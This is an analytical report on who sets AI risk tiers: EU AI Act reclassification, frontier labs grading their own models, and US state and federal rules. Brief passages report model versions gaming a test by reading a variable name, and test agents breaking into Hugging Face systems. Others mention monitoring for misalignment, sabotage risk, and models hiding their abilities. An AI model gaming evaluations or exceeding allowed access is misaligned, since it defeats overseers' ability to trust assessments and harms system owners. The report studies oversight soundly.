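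Financial independence is difficult because a small evaluation company may have only a handful of possible clients, and losing one could mean losing access to that client's models as well as income. The share of an evaluator's revenue that comes from a single developer would be a useful measure, although it would miss an evaluator that works unpaid in return for early access. Scores could help the AI Office decide how much weight to give a result, but they would do less to stop a developer from picking the friendliest evaluator among those with acceptable scores.

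These evaluators test models that are already in the upper tier. A developer that wants to argue its model doesn't belong there could submit an evaluator's results, but the Commission would decide.

Some proposals go further and would license private bodies to do part of the regulator's job. Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, suggest that governments set the outcomes they want, license private regulators to achieve them, and require AI companies to hire one. California state senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 813 in 2025. The original bill would have had the state's attorney general designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" to certify AI developers or their models. Certified developers would have gained some protection in lawsuits over injury or property damage. The bill didn't become law that year.

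| Outside body | Who chooses it | Who pays it | Its part in the tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notified body for biometrics | Usually the developer | The developer | None |
| Notified body for a system under the AI Office | The Commission | The developer | None |
| Evaluator under the EU code | The developer | Normally the developer | None, though its results could serve as evidence |
| Verifier under SB 813 | The developer | Presumably the developer | Decides whether to certify, which affects liability |
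| Licensed private regulator | The developer | The developer | Could write and apply tiers of its own |

SB 813 would give private bodies more power than the table shows. Each verifier would write its own plan for judging whether a developer had reduced its risks to an acceptable level, and the attorney general would approve the plan. The verifier would therefore help define the standard as well as check whether developers met it. If several verifiers had approved plans, a developer could apply to the one whose standard it already met. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to prevent this by monitoring results and withdrawing licences from private regulators that miss their targets. That could work for frequent harms such as fraud, but a lax verifier might have a clean record until a rare catastrophe happened.

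The Gujarat reforms suggest amending SB 813 so that the attorney general assigns the verifier and collects the fee. But Gujarat required its plants to be audited, while certification under SB 813 would be voluntary. A developer that expected a strict verifier could choose not to apply and defend any lawsuits without certification.

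## Frontier models graded by their own developers

Frontier AI companies write their own risk tiers and grade their own models against them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that have published policies for doing this. The policies share several elements, including capability thresholds, which are the points at which an ability would pose a severe risk and require new safeguards.

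### Who does the grading

OpenAI's tiers are the easiest to follow. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which means a model's ability to speed up AI research. Each area has two levels. A "High" model could make existing routes to severe harm much easier, and a "Critical" model could open new ones. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, while a Critical model needs them during development as well. The grading works like this:

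1. Staff run automated tests and follow them with slower, deeper ones, sometimes with help from outside testers.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of senior staff, reviews the results and recommends a grade and safeguards.
3. OpenAI's leadership decides.
4. A committee of the board oversees the process and can reverse the decision.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now at version 3.1, uses "critical capability levels". Staff run early-warning tests meant to alert them before a model reaches one of these levels. According to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, an internal governance body must then approve a safety case, a documented argument that the risk is acceptable, before the company can deploy the model broadly. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, judged the governance section thin and found that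 the company still relies on internal judgment, with limited external accountability.

Anthropic used to have the most formal tiers, called AI Safety Levels (ASLs), but it has largely moved away from them. Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, Anthropic publishes regular risk reports in which it argues how dangerous its models are overall. According to a secondary summary, *Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)*, the company now uses the ASL label only for bundles of safeguards and puts less emphasis on whether a model has crossed a particular threshold. Staff test several versions of a model during training, colleagues comment on the results, and an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer decides.

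| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Staff and some outside testers | Staff and some outside testers | Staff and some outside testers |
| Who recommends | Safety Advisory Group | Staff who prepare the safety case | Staff who review the test results |
| Who decides | Company leadership | An internal governance body | Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Who can object | A board committee, which can reverse the decision | Other internal bodies | Outside reviewers of some risk reports, who can criticise but not overrule |

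### What it took to grade Astra "Critical"

OpenAI's Astra models are the best recent example of a company giving its own models a high risk grade. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity for a forthcoming model. It confirmed the grade on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026) and released the model two days later as GPT-6 Astra.

A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

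Public benchmarks weren't enough to settle this. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. But OpenAI suspected that Astra had learned about some of the flaws in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different one and used that instead.

OpenAI's security experts gave Astra real targets and supervised it without offering any ideas. It broke out of a widely used browser's protections in 29 hours. The experts then realised that the browser build lacked some of the usual defences, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official version. It also went from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

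The outside evidence was more mixed. Irregular, a security company, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI could have cited those results to justify staying at High, or argued that one browser and one operating system aren't "many" systems, but it chose the higher grade.

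The grade led OpenAI to delay parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks. OpenAI now runs automated monitoring for misaligned behaviour when staff or outside customers use Astra with tools, which it says takes significant compute. Security customers also get a weaker product unless OpenAI approves them for a special access programme. Under the ordinary safeguards, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that involve writing a sample attack to prove that a flaw is real, compared with 92% under the programme.

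Some of the delay came from a two-week pause in certain training, which OpenAI imposed after agents in an earlier cyber test broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Astra wasn't involved. OpenAI held back some larger training runs for longer and restarted the main one on 28 August, four days before it announced the Critical grade. Having the safeguards ready first is sensible, but because OpenAI also chose when to announce the grade, outsiders can't tell whether the grade would have stopped a release already scheduled.

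### Grades that rest on the company's own pass marks

OpenAI treated GPT-6 Astra as High in biology, based mainly on four tests of whether it could solve practical laboratory problems. Test results can understate a model's capabilities, so OpenAI also calculated scores that count every refusal as a correct answer.

| Test | OpenAI's threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
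|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Published lab protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Hands-on knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra passed two thresholds on its raw scores and three after the adjustment. OpenAI concluded that, as a precaution, it should treat the model as High. It noted that laboratory studies with real people might eventually change that conclusion.

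OpenAI used four other tests, three of them new, to decide whether Astra was Critical in biology. Astra stayed below the threshold on all four. In one, it had to predict how well coronaviruses enter the cells of different mammals, and its best version scored 0.45 against a threshold of 0.75. OpenAI set the thresholds for the new tests after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and admits that setting them was difficult.

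OpenAI introduced new tests and chose the pass marks just as its own model, Astra, was due to take them, which is awkward. But it had good reasons to replace the old tests. One old test asked models to pick out working proteins without telling them how many there were, and some versions of the model worked out the number from a variable name in the test software. OpenAI says it was working on replacements before it began testing Astra.

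Self-improvement was the closest call. GPT-6 Astra fixed about 78% of a set of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research, which was still below the company's threshold for High. Its successor reached that level eleven weeks later. OpenAI released the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) with two models on 17 November. Both are Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology, but only GPT-6.2 Astra is High in self-improvement (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier*, 2026). In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who is often critical of OpenAI, gave the company credit for admitting this rather than dodging it. He doubted that the models deserved a Critical grade in biology, but he wasn't confident that they didn't.

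### Higher tiers without proof

Companies have sometimes placed a model in a higher risk tier before they knew that it belonged there. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 safeguards, which it had never used before. It hadn't established that the model could substantially help someone with basic technical training make a biological or chemical weapon, but unlike with earlier models, it couldn't rule this out. In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can operate a computer, as High in biology, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the model met the threshold.

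These decisions are evidence that companies grading their own models don't always choose the lowest grade they can defend. They also required fairly little sacrifice. Both companies had prepared the safeguards in advance, and filters for questions about dangerous pathogens affect few paying customers. A rival that released a dangerous model first would have looked reckless by comparison. Choosing the higher tier is harder when it would slow a company's main business.

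In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed AI R&D-4, its threshold at the time for models that could do the work of an entry-level AI researcher. According to its log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026), the model had done so well on most of the automated tests that they no longer helped to rule out that it had crossed the threshold, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. None of them thought that better tools could turn the model into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months.

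Those employees probably knew more about the question than anyone outside the company. But their employer would have had to meet the higher tier's requirements, and 16 people is a small sample for such an important decision. The grade mattered less because Anthropic published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work, which was similar to what the higher tier would have required.

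Anthropic's later models are harder to place in a tier. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the model has no new worrying alignment properties and isn't more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which the company had already assessed as posing very low alignment risk. This argument resembles the EU code's "similarly safe or safer" comparison.

The safeguards now also depend on the customer. In June 2026, Anthropic released one model in two forms. Fable 5 is for general use and blocks high-risk work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5 has those blocks lifted for a small number of trusted partners. Anthropic did the same in September with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. A customer couldn't tell from one grade for the underlying model which safeguards apply.

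A developer can make even a very costly decision outside its own framework. Anthropic kept an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, from public release because of its cyber capabilities. According to the summary *Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)*, Anthropic made that judgment separately, and the policy didn't require it.

### Companies can also rewrite the scale

Frontier companies can change the criteria they use to grade their own models, and all three have done so. A developer that classifies its product under the EU AI Act can misread the high-risk list but can't change it.

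In April 2025 OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). It had previously graded models on persuasion. OpenAI said it would instead address the problem through its usage rules, for example by restricting political campaigning. That may be a reasonable way to handle propaganda, but a model can no longer get a high risk grade for being dangerously persuasive.

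According to The Decoder, the same update let OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that overall risk didn't rise. OpenAI would have to judge for itself, while under pressure from that rival, whether relaxing its safeguards added to the risk.

Eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed the security requirement for that level. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which took effect on 14 May, excluded sophisticated insiders from the thieves that ASL-3 security has to stop. Anthropic may have been right that defending against them was a poor use of effort at that stage, but a company that found it couldn't meet a standard on time would also have reason to call such a change a clarification.

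The biggest rewrite came in February 2026, less than three weeks after Opus 4.6. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the original policy committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Version 3.0 dropped that promise in its original form and separated what Anthropic would do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic (2026) presented the new version as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

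The company gave two main reasons. One was that a careful developer that pauses alone may leave AI development to careless ones. The other was that thresholds had turned out to be blurry. Its models passed most quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results didn't prove that the risk was high. More capable models were available by the time a proper laboratory trial finished.

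The point about blurry thresholds is persuasive, and OpenAI's biology results for GPT-6 Astra show the same problem. The argument about careless rivals is a weaker reason to trust self-grading, because it means the company will follow its own scale only if its competitors are careful too.

Some revisions make a framework stricter. In April 2026, Google DeepMind (2025) updated a post from the previous September to add "tracked capability levels" in certain domains. The reviewer of version 3.1 of the framework thought these levels and a stronger security standard improved it overall.

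### Laws that leave the tiers to the company

Governments have started to turn these voluntary policies into legal duties. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. If they materially change the framework, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days.

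SB 53 doesn't set capability tiers or require a particular test. A developer meets the law's framework requirement by following the framework it wrote, even a weak one, and can be fined up to $1 million per violation for breaking it. This gives its lawyers a reason to keep the framework vague. The fine is also small compared with the cost of delaying a flagship model, so by the earlier inequality, a developer could profit from under-classifying a model even if it were certain to be caught.

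New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also lets developers choose their own risk tiers. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. The Act creates an office to oversee them and sets penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

A company that signs the EU code of practice must define tiers for each systemic risk it identifies. The tiers must be measurable and based at least partly on capabilities, and at least one must be higher than any the model has reached. The company must also justify its choices to the Commission's AI Office. These tiers are separate from the AI Act's upper tier.

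Companies have responded by writing separate documents for regulators. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices fit the California law and the EU code. OpenAI says its Preparedness Framework remains the foundation and includes practices beyond what the law requires. Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework. Separate documents help regulators see which promises are legal commitments, but they may also let a company break a promise in its more ambitious document without breaking the law. SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk might still apply in that case.

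### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public dispute under SB 53 was about GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model OpenAI released in February 2026. OpenAI treated it as High in cybersecurity, the first of its models to get that grade. A few days later the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by not following its own framework. The group read the framework as requiring models graded High in cybersecurity to have safeguards against their own misbehavior, such as deceiving users or hiding their abilities. It said OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without those safeguards.

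OpenAI denied this. It said those safeguards were necessary only if a model combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. GPT-5.3-Codex, it said, lacked that autonomy. The company conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the intended meaning in the report that accompanied the model. OpenAI had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on indirect tests and the judgment of its own experts, including the Safety Advisory Group.

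No fine or public ruling appears to have followed. Only California's attorney general can sue for the penalties, so the watchdog couldn't test its reading of the framework in court. OpenAI has since treated misbehavior by the model itself as one of the two main dangers to guard against at the Critical level, and it released GPT-6 Astra with monitoring for it, but this doesn't settle who was right in February.

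OpenAI may well have intended this interpretation from the start. But the same company wrote the rule, explained its ambiguous part when it released the model, and assessed the fact on which that explanation depended. The watchdog could find the discrepancy only because OpenAI had published both the framework and the grade. Without SB 53, a company that expected this kind of complaint could publish less.

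### Knowledge, speed and self-interest

The best argument for self-grading is that developers know their models far better than anyone else does. OpenAI could test Astra on bugs from its own research and use versions of the model trained not to refuse dangerous requests. Developers can also act quickly. OpenAI released the model with new safeguards within weeks of announcing that it couldn't rule out a Critical grade, while the FDA's De Novo reviews of AI medical devices have typically taken about a year.

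Companies can also replace tests as soon as they stop being useful. By September 2026 OpenAI had retired both tests it had used to identify High cyber capability, because its models had become too good at them. A regulation that named those tests would already be out of date.

A developer that grades its own model bears the cost of a high risk grade, while other people bear much of the harm if the grade is too low. Suppose better safeguards would delay a model at a cost of $300 million, and that without them there is a 1% chance of $100 billion in damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, so the delay is worthwhile for society. But if lawsuits and lost customers could cost the company at most $20 billion, its own expected loss is only $200 million, and it makes more money by releasing the model now. Managers who care about safety may still wait, but the grading procedure doesn't ensure that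 they will.

Independent reviewers have found the published reasoning thin. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post from the newsletter AI Lab Watch, judged the 2025 version clearly better than its predecessor but "underspecified". The framework's sections on safeguards generally didn't state how sure OpenAI had to be that the safeguards worked. An expert who scored companies for the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index in 2025 complained that the companies usually left out the argument connecting a test result to a risk. METR has been more positive about some individual reports. In 2025 it reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk and agreed that the risk was very low, but disagreed with parts of the argument.

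Outside testers can sometimes change what a company releases. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026, three weeks before its launch. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) reports that an early version, with its external filters switched off, rarely refused to help evade the screening meant to stop people from ordering dangerous DNA. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every such request. The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout, so the change strengthened a backup layer of protection.

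SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the launch. OpenAI had already fixed the refusals after the preliminary findings. If the final report had challenged the model's High grade in biology, OpenAI would have had four days to investigate or postpone the release, and SecureBio could not have forced it to do either.

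## How authorities override a developer's classification

Under the EU AI Act, national authorities can reclassify most products, and the Commission can reclassify general-purpose models. None of them appears to have moved a product or model up a tier yet. Outside testers such as SecureBio can't make a developer change its model's tier.

### Reclassifying a product

The procedure in the European Commission's *Article 80* covers systems on the high-risk list that their developers have declared exempt:

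1. If a market surveillance authority has "sufficient reason" to think that an exempted system is high-risk, it must evaluate the system against the exemption conditions and the Commission's guidelines.
2. If it concludes that the system is high-risk, it orders the developer to meet the high-risk requirements and can set a deadline.
3. If people use the system in other countries too, the authority informs the Commission and the other member states.
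4. If the developer misses the deadline, the developer faces a fine, and the authority can restrict sales, ban the system or recall it. The Commission and other member states normally have three months to object to such measures.

Suppose the company with the CV database registers the database as exempt even though it still scores applicants. An official could buy a copy, find the score in an optional setting and give the company six months to comply. The company would have to fix the copies it had sold in other EU countries too. If it met the deadline, it would pay a fine only if the authority could show that the company had chosen the lower tier to get around the rules.

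This procedure may not cover the products that are hardest to find. A developer that thinks its product is outside the list hasn't claimed an exemption, so Article 80, read literally, doesn't apply. An authority could still use its general product-safety powers, because selling a high-risk system without meeting the requirements is a breach whatever the developer believed. That could leave the developer worse off, since Article 80 seems to allow fines only for developers that miss the deadline or misclassify on purpose, and the general rules have no such limit. A cautious developer therefore has some reason to claim the exemption and register, although staying off the register makes discovery much less likely.

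Authorities have had the power to reclassify systems since 2 August 2026, according to the copy of *Article 80* on artificialintelligenceact.eu. But the classification rules for listed uses don't start until December 2027, so authorities have this power for 16 months before developers have to classify those systems.

The AI Office takes the place of national authorities for most systems that companies build on their own models. The European Union's 2026 amendments let AI Office officials enter a company's premises in the EU, copy and seal its records, question its staff and order access to its AI systems. If the company refuses, the AI Office can impose penalties of up to 5% of the company's average daily income or turnover for each day of delay. A national authority that suspects one of these systems can refer it to the AI Office, which has four months to say whether it will act.

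The AI Office can also close a case by making a developer's promises legally binding. A developer could agree to treat its product as high-risk, and nobody would have to prove why it chose the lower tier. The FDA's dispute with WHOOP ended in a similar compromise, without settling which category the product belonged in. The AI Office would at least have to publish the main content of its decision, so other developers could learn from it.

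### The fines, and what counts as intent

Article 80 refers to Article 99 for the size of the fines but doesn't specify which paragraph of Article 99 applies. The middle row of this table is the most natural fit for a system classified in the wrong tier. The percentages are of worldwide annual turnover and come from Osborne Clarke's copy of the amended text.

| Breach | Maximum fine | Company with €2 billion turnover | Start-up with €3 million turnover |
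|---|---|---|---|
| Selling or using a banned system | €35 million or 7% | €140 million | €210,000 |
| Breaking a developer's high-risk duties | €15 million or 3% | €60 million | €90,000 |
| Giving an authority false or misleading information on request | €7.5 million or 1% | €20 million | €30,000 |

The limit is the higher of the two figures for large companies and the lower for small and medium-sized ones. The 2026 amendments extended the lower limit, except for breaches of the bans, to "small mid-caps", companies that have recently outgrown the medium-sized category.

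If the lower tier saves the start-up in the table €1 million, a €90,000 fine won't deter it even if discovery is certain. A medium-sized company with €50 million in turnover faces a fine of up to €1.5 million. If it saved the same €1 million and moving up later cost nothing extra, the chance of discovery would have to reach 67% for the fine to deter it. The lower limits protect small companies from ruin, which is a reasonable aim, but they leave the cost of a forced correction as the only deterrent for many of the companies that sell AI products.

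An authority can fine a developer that meets the deadline only if it shows that the developer misclassified the system "in order to circumvent" the high-risk requirements. A mistaken classification isn't enough, and a careless one probably isn't either. Article 99 mentions negligence, but only as one factor in deciding whether to fine a company and how much.

The authority will rarely find an email that admits the plan. It will usually have to infer the purpose from documents such as these:

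- earlier drafts of the product description, especially if the company removed a feature from the text but left it in the software
- advice from lawyers or engineers that the product was high-risk, if the authority can lawfully obtain it
- sales presentations that promote a use the official description excludes
- the developer's own written assessment of why the system is exempt

The written assessment can help either side. If the company described the scoring feature in it but argued badly that scoring is a preparatory task, the company probably made a mistake. The omission looks deliberate if the assessment never mentions a feature that the sales team demonstrates to every customer.

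Clear guidelines would make intent easier to prove. A company can hardly claim to have misread the rules if the Commission's examples include a product just like its own. But where the guidelines make a fine distinction, as the draft does between a searchable CV database and a sourcing tool, almost any company with a borderline product can offer a believable excuse.

A developer with a debatable product can choose the lower tier, wait to see whether anyone objects, and comply when told to. If correcting the tier later costs no more than complying at the start, then by the earlier inequality, waiting is cheaper on average whenever the chance of discovery is below 100%. An authority could discourage this strategy by setting short deadlines or suspending sales until the developer complies, though it would need a good reason to suspend sales of a product that has harmed nobody.

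Article 99 doesn't list failure to register an exempted system among the breaches with an EU-wide maximum penalty. The penalty therefore depends on national law, unless the AI Office supervises the system, in which case the amendments let the Office fine any infringement of the Act. A weak national penalty would undermine the rest of the procedure.

Member states must report the fines they impose to the Commission every year. Those reports will undercount misclassified systems, because a developer that corrects its mistake on time doesn't pay a fine. Authorities could make those cases public by publishing every reclassification, with or without the company's name.

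### How ready the national authorities are

Many countries were late in deciding who would do this work, and most still hadn't named both required authorities in June 2026. Countries also had to tell the Commission which office would be their single point of contact. Only eight had done so by March, seven months after the deadline, according to a European Parliament briefing cited in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business news service Yicai.

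Anyone who thinks a company has broken the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority, under the article reproduced in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*. In Denmark, this right had little practical value at first. The country still hadn't named its national supervisor on 6 August, four days after most of the Act's remaining rules took effect, according to the newspaper B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026).

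The delays have done little harm to tier decisions so far, because the high-risk rules aren't in force. But an authority that opens shortly before December 2027 would have to hire specialists, learn the guidelines and start checking a register full of exemption claims at the same time. The technical standards are late as well. The European Parliament briefing on the Act's timetable lists only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, as published by October 2026. Until the others are published, an authority that reclassifies a product will be ordering its developer to meet requirements whose technical details are still unsettled.

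In a sign of some progress, national officials compared their experience of market surveillance at a meeting on 18 November, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

### Overriding a model's developer

The Commission's task is simpler for general-purpose models, because developers must notify it within two weeks when a model meets the condition for the upper tier. A developer that wants to stay out of that tier can argue in its notification that the model's specific characteristics mean it "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk.

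Suppose a company trains a model with 2 × 10^25 operations, twice the threshold, but the training data is poor and the model performs no better than free ones from two years earlier. The company has to notify the European Commission, but it could submit its test results and ask the Commission to leave the model out of the upper tier. If the Commission finds the argument too weak, the model stays in that tier. The Commission's text of Article 52 doesn't set a deadline for this decision.

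The developer of a very large model has to justify moving it to a lower risk tier, much as the FDA's class III default puts the burden of proof on the developer. For a hiring tool, that burden falls on the national authority, which has to make the case for a higher tier before it can reclassify the tool.

The Commission can also designate a model itself if it learns that the developer should have reported it but didn't. It can even designate a model that doesn't meet the capability condition, either on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises the AI Office. According to the recital in *CHAPTER V*, the law firm Hannes Snellman's copy of the rules for AI models, the Commission should make an overall assessment that considers factors such as the training data, the number of business and individual users, the model's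 autonomy and the tools it can use. A model with modest abilities and a very large number of users could therefore be placed in the upper tier.

These criteria leave the Commission a lot of discretion, and it has been trying to develop methods for applying them. A pool of experts worked from September 2024 to June 2025 on how to tell when a model might pose systemic risk, and their work led to six reports, including one on compute thresholds (European Commission, 2025).

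A developer that disagrees with a designation can ask the Commission for a reassessment after six months, but only for reasons that have arisen since the decision. The developer of a frontier model might well have replaced it by then. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-6.2 Astra eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra.

The rules on fines are also stricter for models. The Commission can fine a model's developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for an intentional or negligent breach. It could therefore fine a company that carelessly miscounted its training compute and never notified the Commission, without proving that the company meant to avoid the upper tier.

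### The missing list

The Commission must publish a list of models in the upper tier and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. It doesn't appear to have published one as of early December 2026. No official source seems to record the Commission designating a model, or accepting or rejecting a developer's argument. Some websites report such decisions, but these reports are doubtful unless they link to a Commission document.

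The European Commission's designation of ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act (DSA), a separate law on online services, is easy to confuse with these cases, but it doesn't establish the risk tier of the models behind ChatGPT. The Commission made the designation on 31 August 2026. Its *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* classes ChatGPT as a very large search engine, which depends on how many people use it. Stanciuc (2026), in *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*, reported that OpenAI had until the end of November to comply.

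Without the list, outsiders can't notice that a model is missing from it. A researcher who estimates that a model used far more than 10^25 operations can't check whether its developer notified the Commission, successfully argued that the model didn't belong in the upper tier, or said nothing. The list would also protect developers, because customers could see that a model's absence from the upper tier was public.

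### The AI Office's first questions

The Commission gained the power to enforce the model rules on 2 August 2026. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission first used this power on 24 August, when its AI Office sent formal requests to developers. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such developers in the EU, thinks the requests show that the AI Office expects developers to have already checked whether their models meet the criteria for systemic risk. Developers of upper-tier models got extra questions, so the AI Office must have its own idea of which models those are, even without a public list.

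The European Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevent theft of their models, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. Separately, it asked more than 30 companies about copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described the questions in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a further request and then fine the company for ignoring it. It can also evaluate a model itself or order specific changes.

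The reported questions are about how developers manage risk, not whether their models are in the right tier. That is a sensible place to start because the best-known frontier models are far above the compute threshold, so their tier is hardly in doubt. The harder cases are models just below the threshold and models from companies the AI Office has never dealt with.

In November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about recent safety incidents, asking how many there had been, whether they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed as a result. In an open letter that month, which Uuk summarises, several civil-society groups, researchers and members of the European Parliament complained that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to check those declarations itself, including those about how much compute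 a developer used.

Checking compute would be especially useful for tier decisions because the threshold is a number. Authorities could use a developer's electricity bills, chip purchases and cloud contracts to estimate the most training it could have done. The estimate wouldn't be precise, but it could reveal that a company had reported only half the compute it used.

### Asking first in South Korea

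South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, lets a company confirm its system's risk tier with the government before launch. The higher tier, "high-impact" AI, covers uses in areas such as hiring, lending and medical devices. A company must first consider for itself whether its system is high-impact. If it isn't sure, it can ask the Ministry of Science and ICT, which can consult a committee of experts and normally has 30 days to answer. The ministry gives an official confirmation, whereas an American company that sends the FDA a 513(g) request for a similar reason gets only advice.

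Letting companies ask the ministry how a product should be classified helps honest companies whose products are hard to classify, and it would help with many borderline cases in the EU. It does much less about companies that prefer not to know, because asking is optional and an unwelcome answer leaves a record. The ministry can investigate suspected violations and order a company to stop or correct them, but the maximum fine for ignoring such an order is 30 million won (about $20,000). The government has also promised not to impose fines for at least a year.

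A confirmation procedure would work better if failing to ask had legal consequences. For instance, a government could presume that a company acted in good faith if it asked and described its product honestly, and that it was negligent if it never asked even though its product's classification was clearly in doubt. The EU could then fine companies for careless as well as deliberate misclassification, without punishing those that had tried to classify their products correctly.

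### Withdrawing models without a tier

A government that doesn't have to follow a tier procedure can overrule a developer quickly, as the United States has shown. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict who may receive sensitive technology, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Both were available again on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October 2026 Lawfare article, describes these events and argues that the result is a licensing system in practice.

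An executive order that same month had called for a voluntary framework under which companies would show the government their top models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it created no licensing requirement, so a developer reading it could reasonably have concluded that it would not need anyone's approval to release a model.

The export controls took effect far faster than any procedure in the AI Act is likely to, and speed matters if a model is helping people attack hospitals. But export controls don't sort models into risk tiers, so a developer can't use them to work out what it must do to stay on the market. The 19 days without the models also hurt customers who had built products on them, whether or not the government was right about the danger.

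Members of Congress have since proposed more regular procedures. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three proposals, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The table's last column is an inference from those powers.

| Proposal | Distinctive feature | Who would probably decide the tier |
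|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards | The developer, unless the government blocks the model |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Approval before the release of an advanced model | The government, before release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside AI companies | The developer at first, with government evaluators able to challenge it early |

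The MONITOR Act is the closest to the FDA's premarket approval. Its effect would depend largely on who decides whether a model is "advanced" enough to need approval. If developers decide, a company could avoid approval by under-classifying its model, just as an EU company can avoid a notified body.

The FRONTIER Act would let the government block a model however its developer had classified it. But without binding standards, it would be hard for a company to predict what would get its model blocked, and for a court to decide whether the government had been fair. The SAFE AI Act would give officials the best information, since they could watch tests as they happened. But evaluators who spend years inside one company may come to share its view of what is safe, and most of the Act's measures would take 18 months to start.

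### What makes an override credible

A developer will take the threat of an override seriously if the authority is likely to find a misclassification, understand it and act before the product is obsolete. EU law gives authorities enough power to do this, so the weaknesses are mostly practical.

One constraint is staffing. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people when its new powers began. They have to understand biology, cybersecurity and AI training well enough to argue with companies that employ some of the best specialists in each. The 2026 amendments promise the AI Office "adequate resources" but leave the amount to the ordinary budget process. They also let it bring in outside experts and recover its enforcement costs from companies that break the rules, but it can recover those costs only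 after a case succeeds, and it needs staff to find the case first. In October, Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, was still reporting criticism of the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

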